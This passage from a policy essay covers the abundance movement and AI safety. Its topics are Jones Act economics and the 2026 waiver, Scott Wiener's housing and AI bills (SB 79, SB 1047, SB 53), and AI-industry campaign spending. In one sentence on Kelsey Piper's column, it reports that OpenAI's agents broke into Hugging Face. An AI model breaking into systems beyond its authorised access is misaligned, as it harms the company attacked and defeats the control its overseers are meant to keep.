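In the model, cheaper shipping lowers East Coast fuel prices only where Gulf fuel replaces imports completely. Buyers in a region that still needs some foreign gasoline have to pay the import price. Gulf gasoline could have replaced all the imports to the southeastern coast, but usually not all those farther north, so the Southeast gains most.

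Kellogg and Sweeney found that East Coast prices would have been lower by an average of $0.63 a barrel for gasoline, $0.80 for jet fuel and $0.82 for diesel. A barrel holds 42 gallons, so drivers would have saved about 1.5 cents a gallon on gasoline. People on the Gulf would have paid slightly more, because local refiners could have sold their fuel for more elsewhere.

| Yearly change without the Jones Act, 2018–2019 | East Coast | Gulf Coast | Total |
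|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel consumers | +$896 million | −$127 million | +$769 million |
| Fuel producers | −$573 million | +$205 million | −$367 million |

Kellogg and Sweeney put the net gain at $403 million a year, a little over a dollar per American. Subtracting $367 million from $769 million gives $402 million, and the difference is probably due to rounding. They expect the long-run gain to be larger, because their model holds production and consumption fixed. Estimates for the whole economy range from under $700 million to $19 billion a year, partly because it is hard to predict how much buyers would switch from foreign goods to American ones if domestic shipping were cheap.

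These results give Balsa's compensation plan some support, since consumers gain about twice what producers lose. But the producers in the study sell fuel, and Balsa also has to satisfy shipyards, carriers and crews. A LessWrong reviewer of *Repeal the Jones Act of 1920* liked the post but doubted that repeal was feasible, partly because so many people would need compensation.

Mowshowitz's larger complaint is that the Jones Act has failed by its own standard. The eligible fleet shrank from 181 ships in 2000 to 93 in 2019, according to EconoFact, which publishes short briefings by economists. Balsa Research (2025) also found 93 in federal data for April 2025. These figures don't prove that the law caused the decline, but they weaken the claim that it preserves a fleet for wartime.

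### What the 2026 waiver showed

On March 17, 2026, as fuel prices rose during the war with Iran, the Trump administration waived the Jones Act for energy products and fertilizer, at first for 60 days. The waiver was a partial test of shipping deregulation, and the government then published data on every voyage made under it.

The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) mapped the first 45 voyages in May. In the first 50 days, foreign tankers carried about 1.59 million barrels of fuel from the Gulf to the West Coast, roughly four times as much as had moved by water in all of 2025. The United States is one of the world's leading propane exporters, but no ship in the Jones Act fleet can carry propane in bulk, so Puerto Rico had been buying it from places as far away as Chile. The Cato Institute found that two foreign tankers brought the island more propane from the mainland than it had received in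 the previous six years combined.

Colin Grabow (2026) followed the data for 99 days and found that traffic rose from 2.5 cargo movements a week in March to 13.8 in May. He also found that propane deliveries to Puerto Rico were running at about 83 times their usual rate, partly because the island used to get so little.

Defenders of the Jones Act argue that foreign ships on the waiver voyages took work from American ones. Cato replied that American tankers were reportedly all busy, so the foreign ships were carrying cargo that would otherwise have come from abroad or not moved at all. Argus, which reports on energy markets, thought Jones Act vessels were probably near most of these voyages. But Argus counted tug-and-barge units and thousands of smaller barges in the domestic fleet, while Cato was referring to tankers, and a nearby vessel may not be free. Balsa tracked the Jones Act ships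 during the waiver and found no effect on them, but it wants the law repealed. The propane voyages are the best evidence that foreign ships did not take American work, because no American ship could have made them.

The waiver had little effect on gasoline prices. The American Maritime Partnership, which represents the domestic shipping industry, calculated that all the gasoline delivered under the waiver would cover about 21 hours of national demand. Schuler (2026), in *Report Challenges National Security Case for Extended Jones Act Waiver*, reported that a consulting firm found no meaningful price relief and no military need for the waiver. The partnership paid for that study, but its finding on prices is close to what we would expect from Kellogg and Sweeney's estimate of a cent and a half. Cheaper gasoline, which some politicians promised, was one of the weaker reasons to suspend the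 law.

Supporters of repeal tried to use the opening. In May R Street (2026), a free-market think tank, joined a coalition asking Congress to end the Jones Act permanently. In June *The Jones Act Fails America* (2026), a brief from the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, used Balsa's figures on American shipbuilding, as Balsa had hoped others would. But 52 House Republicans, including Speaker Mike Johnson, sent President Trump a letter asking him to let the waiver lapse in August, according to Argus' *Republicans urge Trump to restore Jones Act* (2026).

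The administration extended the Jones Act waiver but made it much harder to use, replacing a general permission with a requirement to get approval for each voyage. Schuler (2026), in *Jones Act Waiver Extended Another 90 Days*, describes the new procedure. A company must name the ship, cargo and route and explain how the voyage serves national defense. The Maritime Administration then looks for an American ship that could do the job, and the Department of War makes the final decision. The government had granted about 300 waivers under the earlier rules, according to MarineLink's *White House to Extend Jones Act Shipping Waiver* (2026), but only about 48 between August and mid-November. The monthly rate fell by roughly 70 percent, though calmer oil markets after an interim peace deal in June may explain some of the drop.

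The latest waiver extension runs until February 14, 2027, but the Jones Act remains law, and only Congress can repeal it. The offshore shipping industry's trade group told Schuler that every extension sends investment overseas, because investors can no longer count on a protected market. If that's right, a long series of temporary waivers may be worse for American shipbuilding than keeping the law or repealing it with compensation.

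### Coefficient Giving

Balsa is tiny. Coefficient Giving, which runs the $120 million abundance fund, is the largest organization that supports both causes. AI safety is only one of about a dozen causes it supports, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, but it is by far the field's biggest funder.

Coefficient Giving has funded housing reform since 2015. One early grant went to Open New York, a group that campaigned for "City of Yes", New York's largest zoning overhaul in 60 years. On AI, it began funding training programs and research centers more than ten years ago. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Alexander Berger recalls that this spending felt highly speculative at the time. One of the training programs has since taught hundreds of people, over 80 percent of whom went on to work in AI safety or security. In an essay in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, the funder describes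 housing and AI as the same kind of bet, in which early money for a small community of advocates or researchers produced surprisingly good results.

Berger and Oehlsen's *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety* gives the fullest explanation of how the two causes fit together. They look for valuable things that neither markets nor voters will pay for. New housing is one example, because its future tenants have no vote. Protection against an AI catastrophe is another. Everyone would benefit from it, so no company can charge for it, and competition pushes companies to spend on making their models more capable instead. Investors already spend heavily on improving AI, so a charity's money would add little there.

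Berger and Oehlsen also argue that safety helps progress. They attribute the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania partly to poor safety measures, and they blame the public reaction for a 30-year gap in new American nuclear plants. If the reactor had been safer, the country might now have more nuclear power. They think AI could suffer a similar backlash.

Berger and Oehlsen acknowledge that the two goals sometimes conflict. They cite NEPA as a well-intended rule that now delays clean energy, and they criticize ethics boards that can hold up low-risk research for months. They also describe a conflict within their own grants. The abundance fund pays for work on how to run science better, which could speed up biology and so make engineered pandemics more likely. In response, they devoted about 20 percent of that part of the fund to work that helps with biosecurity, which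 they believe is enough to reduce the danger on balance. The figure is a judgment, and they say their colleagues disagree about how large the biological risks are.

The market-failure argument is more useful for deciding where a charity should spend its next dollar than for deciding what the law should forbid. Berger and Oehlsen think the median outcome from AI is likely to be very good. They also fund advocacy for skilled immigration so that American companies can hire the best AI researchers, which would probably speed AI up. Their essay gives reasons to treat AI as unusually dangerous, but it doesn't argue for a pause or a ban on superintelligence. Coefficient Giving therefore works on both subjects, but its own account doesn't show that it supports strict AI limits.

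Critics on the left go further and accuse donors of steering the abundance movement toward the AI industry's interests. The funder has long paid people to work on the risks of AI, which makes a simple version of that accusation harder to defend.

### Yglesias, The Argument and the Institute for Progress

Yglesias has written in favor of looser zoning for much of his career, including in a 2012 book, *The Rent Is Too Damn High*. When he warned against assuming that every technology is good, he left room for limits on AI but didn't specify them. In September 2026, a few days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Yglesias published a plan to prevent "a reckless sprint to recursive self-improvement". In it, he sets out what should happen and what should come first. Because the plan targets recursive self-improvement, it would leave most uses of AI alone.

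He also explains why many people who fear AI keep building it. In 2015 Google dominated the field, and OpenAI's founders made it a nonprofit because they worried about one profit-seeking company owning such a dangerous technology. So from the start, many people joined the industry because of the danger. He notes that most people who worry about safety have since changed their minds about openness and now prefer private testing to releasing everything.

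In the piece, Yglesias asks skeptics to argue about the risk itself rather than how odd the worriers are, but he doesn't try to convert the skeptics. He agrees that the worriers are odd, since devoting a career to superintelligence ten years ago was an eccentric choice. But the founders of successful long-shot companies are often eccentric too, and some of the worriers became very rich by being right about where the technology was going.

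The Argument, an online magazine, also covers both subjects. Its founder, Jerusalem Demsas, became known for reporting on the housing shortage. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who made the case for AI safety on Yglesias's podcast in 2021, now writes for it. A day or so before Coxon's resignation became news, Piper (2026) argued in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that governments should regulate "the people spending billions to build a machine god". Both OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand as much of their research as possible to AI within about two years, although Piper thought a reader might expect the leading developers to increase human oversight after OpenAI's agents recently broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People would eventually just read the results of experiments that AI systems had run.

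Her argument would appeal to someone who dislikes permitting, because it objects to a particular plan by a few companies. The Argument is good evidence that the same editors take both subjects seriously. It is weaker evidence of a shared program, because a magazine's writers don't have to agree with each other.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that gets money from Coefficient Giving, only partly fits the combination of deregulation and limits on AI. It wants the United States to do more science and build faster, and one of its leaders, Caleb Watney, calls the country "the R&D lab for the world". It has also worked on AI security, but it supports faster construction of the data centers and power plants that AI needs. Someone who wanted to stop superintelligence would normally want to slow that construction, or at least get something in return for it. The institute's position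 makes more sense if the aim is to have powerful AI built in America with good protection against theft and misuse, which is a respectable position but different from wanting to build everything except superintelligence.

### How large the group is

By a strict count, very few writers and organizations support both causes. Mowshowitz and Yglesias clearly support both more building and some binding limit on advanced AI. The Argument publishes arguments for both, and Coefficient Giving funds work on both subjects. The Institute for Progress is also interested in AI security but wants AI infrastructure built faster. Mowshowitz's blog has tens of thousands of readers, but they don't necessarily agree with him.

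The group may be growing. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) appeared two days after Coxon resigned. In it, Thompson asked why people would build something they thought might destroy the world. Because he co-wrote *Abundance*, many readers interested in housing will see the question. He also asked whether the fears rest on misconceptions, so his interest alone doesn't make him a supporter of the AI exception.

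Hardly anyone divides their effort evenly. Balsa's staff work on shipping, while its founder, Mowshowitz, works mostly on AI. In September 2026 he complained in *AI #185* that a week didn't have enough days for all the AI posts he needed to publish. His weekly roundup for November 19, *AI #195* (2026), takes about an hour to read, and he had several more AI posts waiting. He is careful about endorsing particular limits. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he declined to endorse Plan A, a proposed deal with China to slow AI down, but asked people to study it seriously.

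Yglesias, by contrast, writes less about AI than about deregulation. He has spoken regularly with AI safety researchers for years, but says he has only "dabbled" in writing about AI and keeps resisting the urge to let it take over his column.

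## Legislators who write both housing and AI laws

Scott Wiener, a Democrat elected to the California Senate from San Francisco in 2016, wrote some of the state's best-known housing laws and its first law on frontier AI. Unlike Mowshowitz and Yglesias, he has had to find majorities for both positions. In November 2026 he won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress.

### How SB 79 overrides city zoning

Zoning can limit a city to little more than its current population. In the 1970s, Los Angeles had about 2.8 million people and zoning that in theory allowed for 10.5 million, according to a Mother Jones profile of Wiener. The city then cut that capacity to 4.1 million, and its population is now 3.9 million. To add many more homes, such a city has to change its rules or grant exceptions, and each of those decisions is a veto point.

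Wiener's approach is to have the state, rather than city councils, decide in advance whether an area can have apartments. SB 79, which he passed in 2025, lets developers build large apartment buildings near public transit even where city rules forbid them. It also overrides many of the procedural objections that neighbors use to delay projects. In Lafayette, by contrast, the council could rezone the site for fewer homes after the developer had applied.

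An earlier law, SB 828 of 2018, changed how California calculates the number of homes each city must plan for. Under a rule called the builder's remedy, a city that plans for too few can lose its power to refuse large projects. That threat can push cities to plan for enough homes even where no developer uses the remedy.

The idea behind SB 79 came from Brian Hanlon, a founder of the modern YIMBY movement. Early YIMBYs fought for one building at a time. Hanlon thought this would never work in rich suburbs with plenty of jobs, because residents would keep saying no. In 2017 he brought Wiener a memo that proposed legalizing denser housing near major transit stations and protecting new homes from spurious lawsuits under the state's environmental law.

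Wiener's first attempt, SB 827, failed in 2018, and a second bill failed after that. The failures may still have been useful. Fellow state senator Nancy Skinner told Mother Jones that opponents were so busy with Wiener's bill that they paid little attention to hers on backyard apartments. SB 79 eventually passed, clearing four of its six committees by a single vote, the Assembly by two votes and the Senate by one. Shannon Grove, a Republican from Bakersfield, cast the last vote it needed after realizing late that she hadn't voted.

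Wiener has used similar methods outside housing. His campaign page, *Scott Wiener is the Original Abundance Leader*, lists a law requiring cities to approve simple solar installations immediately through an app and another exempting some bus, light rail and bicycle projects from environmental review.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener took up AI because people in the industry asked him to. In an interview on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he recalled a series of dinners and salons with startup founders and employees of AI companies who were excited about their work but worried that the public was relying on the companies' nonbinding promises. In 2023 he published an outline of a bill and texted it to venture capitalists and others, including people he expected to dislike it, but hardly anyone responded.

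Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the same threshold Mowshowitz had suggested two months earlier. Wiener's office wrote in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that such a model would cost over $100 million to train and would be substantially more powerful than any system then in existence. Companies training smaller models had no new duties under the bill.

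According to the bill summary quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), a blog on AI law, the bill would have required developers to have a written safety and security protocol and the ability to shut a covered model down completely before training it. Developers would also have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, such as by helping someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. A developer that skipped the tests could have been liable if harm occurred. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

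These duties go beyond the first rung of the ladder in section 1, because developers had to run tests as well as describe them. But the bill didn't require anyone's approval before release. It covered mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and automated crime, and didn't ban building superintelligence.

For about three months the bill attracted little attention. Then several people with popular X accounts who want AI to advance as fast as possible attacked it, and the fight became national. Wiener amended the rules on open models and shutdown. He complained to Frazier and colleagues that opponents were describing a far more expansive bill than he had written, and admitted that some supporters were too. CalMatters (2024) reported that Meta opposed the bill while Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported it. Geoffrey Hinton also supported it, saying it took "a very sensible approach".

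The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49–15, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The Senate then agreed to the amended version by 29–9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, lists the votes as 48–16 and 30–9, probably because a few members added or changed votes after the first count.

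Wiener's congressional campaign cites a third figure, 32–1, which was the Senate's first vote. *SB 1047* (2024), a June 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, already lists that vote. Over the summer, opposition in the Senate grew from one member to nine.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that it regulated models by size instead of by how people used them, so it would exempt small models used for high-stakes decisions and cover large ones used for harmless work.

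### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on AI policy. Wiener describes two of its members as opponents of SB 1047 and one as more sympathetic. While the group worked, Wiener introduced SB 53 with only the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. When the group reported in spring 2025, he added its recommendations on transparency to the bill.

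| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Models costing over $100 million to train | Fuller disclosure from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write one before training | Publish it |
| Testing for critical harm | Required | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped |
| Liability for skipping safety tests | Included | Dropped |
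| Whistleblower protections | Included | Included |
| CalCompute | Created | Planned, if the state funds it |
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 |

Wiener described the change to Frazier and colleagues as one from a liability law, SB 1047, to a transparency law, SB 53. He said a company with no safety policy may say so under SB 53, but he expects embarrassment to keep most companies from doing that. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

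Wiener says earlier law protected employees only when they reported a legal violation. SB 53's whistleblower provision also protects them when they report something dangerous but legal. CalCompute shrank, and the California Legislature's text now calls for a plan by January 1, 2027, if the state provides money.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025), presented the restriction as good for the industry. The law belongs on the first two rungs of the ladder.

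*Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026), from his campaign, goes further, proposing a federal AI regulator, minimum safety standards, outside checks and steep fines. A court could order a developer that repeatedly and willfully broke the standards to stop development until it complied. This is the closest Wiener comes to proposing a pause, and it would apply only to the offending developer.

Wiener holds a weaker form of the AI exception than Mowshowitz does. He wants stricter rules for frontier AI, but his platform would not ban superintelligence, and a company that followed the rules could keep building more capable models. He also wants faster approval of data centers that run on clean energy, though they would pay a fee toward new transmission capacity.

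### How Wiener explains doing both

The podcast host Kevin Frazier listed Wiener's work on housing, transit and homelessness and asked why he had spent so much political capital on AI. Wiener answered with the story about the dinners and offered no general theory of which technologies need more rules and which need fewer.

A remark by Wiener in a Mother Jones profile comes closer to explaining why he works on both housing and AI. He says he looks for issues that will improve people's lives "in areas that others aren't working on." The remark is there to explain why he took up housing, but it would also explain why he took up AI in 2023, when few legislators had tried to write binding rules for frontier models. Balsa Research and Coefficient Giving choose their causes in much the same way.

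Scott Wiener's campaign pages treat housing and AI separately. His abundance page attributes shortages of housing, health care and clean energy to leaders who tolerate delay and put process first. It mentions AI only under CalCompute, as something the state should supply more of. This is partly because the page predates the passage of SB 79, and SB 53 began as little more than CalCompute and whistleblower protections. But the page lists housing bills that failed and leaves out SB 1047. His technology platform mentions housing once, to say that data centers shouldn't get in the way of building millions of homes.

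Wiener's housing record offers an obvious defense of his AI bills, since he wrote SB 79 and would be hard to portray as reflexively opposed to building things. None of these sources makes that argument. Frazier, who disagrees with Wiener on many AI questions, treated the housing laws as evidence that Wiener is a creative and serious policymaker.

Wiener did bring up permitting when the other host, Alan Rozenshtein, asked whether CalCompute might end up like California's long-delayed high-speed rail. He agreed that the state keeps creating unnecessary obstacles and said "we need to get out of our own way." Later he called it humiliating that Texas and Florida, both smaller states, produce more clean energy than California.

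The interview also exposed a possible inconsistency about which level of government should decide. In housing, Wiener takes power away from cities because a shortage in one city affects the whole region. Rozenshtein argued similarly that Congress seems like the right place to regulate AI, because a new frontier model affects people in Minnesota as much as people in California.

Wiener agreed that a good federal law would be ideal. But he pointed out that Congress still hasn't passed a basic data privacy law, and he opposes preemption by a federal law with weak rules or none. His two positions are consistent if power should go to the level of government that is willing to act. An opponent could reply that he simply favors whichever level will adopt the policies he wants.

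### The split over SB 1047

Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that the AI fight was "exceptionally painful" and that some of his supporters "are no longer supporters as a result of it." He didn't name them or say whether they had also turned against his housing bills.

Newsom vetoed Wiener's AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but signed every bill Wiener passed in 2025, including SB 79 on housing and SB 53 on AI. Wiener said 2025 was his first year without a veto.

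Wiener also kept plenty of support from wealthy people in technology. During the 2026 primary, Abundant Future, a political committee named after the abundance agenda, paid for canvassing on his behalf. Mission Local (2026) named its funders as Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, Yelp's chief executive Jeremy Stoppelman, the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, and the venture capitalists Michael Moritz and Jeremy Liew. Tan and Larsen also supported his campaign directly, according to KQED (2026). Abundant Future also received $500,000 from Public First Action, an AI safety group that backs candidates who favor AI regulation.

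Campaign filings show what these donors gave but not where each of them had stood on SB 1047, so they can't show whether any opponents of the bill forgave him. The donors also had other reasons to prefer Wiener. One of his main rivals, Saikat Chakrabarti, had worked for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and Abundant Future spent $764,000 attacking him. The Intercept (2026) reported that Wiener opposed two proposed wealth taxes, which matched the priorities of two top donors to a super PAC supporting him. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give the money to candidates.)

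### The San Francisco race

The top two candidates in California's June primary advanced to the general election regardless of party. Wiener faced Connie Chan, a city supervisor with strong union support and Pelosi's endorsement (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). In October, Public First Action reportedly put another $3 million behind Wiener. Zhou thought this might exceed everything Chan's own campaign had raised (*AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*, 2026). Chan conceded the day after the election, when she trailed 44.5 to 55.5 percent (Zhou and Rivano Barros, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*, 2026).

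Both candidates were Democrats, so the national swing toward their party can't explain the result. The effect of Public First's spending is still hard to judge because Wiener was already the favorite to finish first in the primary. By May he had raised about $3.9 million, six times as much as Chan, and he had the state party's endorsement.

The result also doesn't show that voters wanted Wiener's particular combination of policies, though it does at least show that a legislator could write the country's most disputed AI bill and still win a seat in the industry's home city. Wiener says AI doesn't resonate with people as much as housing does, but he cites polls in which nearly 80 percent of Californians supported SB 1047, with even higher support among tech workers. Frazier gave polls about AI little weight, comparing them to asking people whether quasars will end the world.

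### Alex Bores and the campaign money

Fortune (2026) dates AI companies' serious involvement in election campaigns to the 2024 fight over SB 1047. By 2026, most of the campaign money came through two networks, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another of its largest donors. Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit said in June that it had raised over $80 million, according to *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026).

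People often describe Public First as Anthropic's network. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the company's first gift as help for candidates, but Anthropic stipulated that its donations could not pay for election spending, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The restriction may matter less than it sounds, since money given for public education frees other money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million. Public First is not a campaign against superintelligence. The independent researcher Molly White told NPR that the contest between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic", in a story carried by Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

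The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. He ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Opponents argued in an early advertisement that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to an NPR report on WYSU (2026). Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

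Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. The side that spent more lost, but voters did not clearly reject AI regulation, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterward that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The outside money in this race was about AI, so the result is little evidence of how voters judge AI limits combined with housing reform.

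Published totals for AI campaign money differ because they cover different groups and periods:

| What the figure covers | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks, primaries only | $50.7 million | Sledge |
| Both networks, for or against Bores | $21.3 million | Sledge |
| Groups favoring lighter rules, to late June | $22 million | Fortune |
| Groups favoring stronger rules, to late June | Nearly $28 million | Fortune |
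| AI super PACs, whole cycle, 68 seats | $79 million | Stan |

Donors gave much more than these groups spent on races. In September, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put contributions from AI companies and a few leading figures at over $180 million. Leading the Future had planned to spend $125 million but finished with just over $20 million unspent. According to figures in Fortune, the groups that want stronger rules had outspent their opponents by late June.

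### Reading the results in a wave year

Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive general election was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that most of the Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races also lost. Opponents of the industry took this as proof that its money had become a political liability.

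Republican groups' spending did badly almost everywhere. According to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), the two main committees allied with Republican leaders in Congress spent $567 million in the general election, but only about 3 percent of it supported winners or opposed losers. The share was about 96 percent of $557 million for their Democratic counterparts. A Republican who was backed by AI money and lost may well have lost without it.

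To measure the effect of AI money, we would have to compare candidates who received it with similar candidates in similar districts who didn't. Few races allow that comparison. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway, so its wins are no better evidence of the money's effect than its losses.

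Primaries are a better test because the candidates usually belong to the same party. Fortune concluded in June, after 35 elections, that AI companies were getting very little for their money. Axios found in July that candidates weren't clearly winning or losing on AI alone (*Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). But the networks choose whom to support, even in primaries. Their money will look more effective than it is if they pick candidates who are already ahead, and less effective if they spend to rescue candidates who are behind.

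## Abundance advocates who want AI included, and those who stay out of it

Leading the Future's donors have money at stake in light AI rules, but people with no financial stake can also support such rules because of the abundance agenda itself. If approval requirements made homes scarce, adding similar requirements to a promising new technology looks like repeating the mistake. Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas who questioned Wiener about his AI bills on the *Scaling Laws* podcast, makes this case in detail.

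### From zoning hearings to AI audits

*How Applying Abundance Thinking to AI Could Help Humanity Flourish* (Frazier, 2025) opens with a fictional scenario. China blockades Taiwan in late 2028, Russia sabotages the company whose machines print advanced chips, and the world runs short of computing power. Congress sets aside $750 billion for chip production, but every project needs the unanimous approval of a board drawn from five agencies, and by 2031 the government has handed out only $50 billion. The big AI companies get by on the computers they already have, but a university project that predicts severe storms shuts down. Some historians later blame its absence for deaths in the 2030 hurricane season.

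Frazier thinks the United States is already short of four things AI needs: computing power, data, trained people and energy. He mostly wants the government to supply more of them, through public computing centers, public data banks and better training. He also borrows a proposal from two Institute for Progress researchers for special zones where energy projects for data centers would get permits faster. Wiener's CalCompute is a small version of the public computing idea, so the two men agree on a good deal, but they disagree more about state rules. Frazier argues that when each state writes its own rules, startups suffer more than established companies with large legal departments.

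Frazier developed that complaint while Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws. In *From Paralysis to Progress*, he argues that procedures rarely work as intended because the people who use them are those with the most time, money and interest. Zoning hearings, for example, draw homeowners rather than future tenants. The government may also lack the staff or expertise to run the system it has created. His example is California's privacy agency, which has struggled to become fully operational.

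Even a procedure that works as planned can defeat its own purpose. Environmental impact statements under NEPA take three years on average for certain projects, and the money and expertise that go into the paperwork are not available for green projects. Procedure also makes decisions slower and harder to predict, so some developers build in another state or never apply, and projects that are never proposed can't be counted.

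Frazier sees the same pattern in three state measures. New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, proposed audits. Colorado's AI Act imposed extensive reporting duties, and Vermont had considered a new government body to oversee AI. He thinks that together they justify "a strong presumption of procedure-induced paralysis", even if each might look harmless alone. He expects that small companies would give up, move away or sell to larger ones that can afford the compliance work. He wants lawmakers to define measurable results for safety and fairness and let developers decide how to reach them. He also wants a federal framework that could override conflicting state laws, though he says he isn't asking for a free-for-all.

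The point about deterrence is the most persuasive part of Frazier's argument, but it is also where supporters of the AI exception stop agreeing with him. If nobody should build superintelligence yet, a rule that discourages people from trying has its intended effect. Frazier asks readers to begin by recognizing that AI's long-term benefits are overwhelmingly positive, and most of his conclusion depends on that premise.

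His account of who turns up at hearings could also support the other side. Like the homeowners, AI companies have a concentrated interest in the outcome, and they can pay people to attend. The people an AI catastrophe would harm, like the absent tenants, are scattered and mostly unaware of the hearing, and some are not yet born.

Standards for results work well when a regulator can measure the result, such as how often a model gives useful help to someone building a weapon. For a superintelligence, they have the same problem as compensation after the fact.

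The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Colorado's law mainly covers AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, so someone who wants to stop superintelligence could join Frazier in opposing it. The benefits he fears losing, such as better storm forecasts, schools and public health, don't obviously require a superintelligence either. His favorite success story is Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program that helped produce COVID vaccines in seven months. It cut delays and gave drug companies new incentives, but the vaccines still had to pass large trials and get government authorization before public use. An abundance advocate can therefore admire a program that required approval before release, as long as the approval was quick.

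### Technology as a wider set of choices

Marc Andreessen, one of Leading the Future's largest donors, goes much further than Frazier. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 has a chapter on abundance, which he says comes from markets and technology, and above all from plentiful intelligence and energy. On this view, people who slow technology down keep everyone poorer. He describes blocking the creation of an AI that would have saved lives as a form of murder.

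In an earlier essay for a16z, his venture capital firm, Andreessen called developing AI "a moral obligation". He argued that every important technology, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic, and that fear of AI is the latest. A long record of false alarms is some reason to discount a new one, but many of the people building AI warn that it might kill everyone, which the engineers who built electric lighting generally didn't say about their work.

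Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto and then gave a more careful argument in *Thoughts on techno-optimism* (2023). He starts from the idea that technology gives a society more options, and the society then chooses among them. Americans use networked cameras to watch a pet rabbit, while China's government uses them to watch its minorities, and Smith attributes the difference to society's choice. He notes that some scientists and engineers have argued against building AI and nuclear weapons. He argues that anyone who refuses to build a technology because of how it might be used is assuming that inventors can judge better than society how people should use it.

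That objection applies to a researcher who quits in protest, but much less to a legislature that limits AI, because passing laws is one of the ways a society chooses. The argument also assumes that people will keep making the choices. If a superintelligence pursued its own goals and people couldn't stop it, the technology would narrow humanity's choices rather than widen them.

Smith also had reservations about the manifesto. Andreessen listed government planning and bureaucracy among his enemies, but Smith thought technology needs a good deal of both. He pointed to public funding for the internet and the COVID vaccines, and to consumer protections that made cars and air travel safe. He would replace NEPA with a competent agency that quickly decides whether a project obeys environmental law and lets it go ahead if it does. A techno-optimist with these views could accept a fast, competent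 AI regulator.

James Pethokoukis, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, attacks the bans directly. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, published thirteen days after Coxon resigned, Pethokoukis (2026) described people across the political spectrum who dislike the risk and disruption of technology-driven capitalism. He called their demands for a permanent ban on superintelligence "inevitable". His think tank is on a list of abundance organizations from Inclusive Abundance, a group that helps organize the movement, so this is partly a disagreement among allies.

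Pethokoukis also says that the interests that once demanded social upheaval to prevent extinction by climate change now cast AI as the final threat to the species, though he does think carbon pollution is a real problem. Two weeks after the article on bans, Pethokoukis (2026), in *Less ‘Dune,’ more ‘Foundation’*, accused "AI doomers" of taking their script from Frank Herbert's novel. He preferred Isaac Asimov's story of patience through a crisis.

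These arguments mostly explain why people worry, and they fit some of those people badly. Mowshowitz founded an organization to expose American shipping to foreign competition, so a dislike of economic disruption probably doesn't explain his worry. Worried people can also be right, so Pethokoukis still needs a reason to think the danger isn't there.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

Abundance advocates who want AI included usually argue that it will be like other important inventions, and that people will be able to fix its problems as they appear. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

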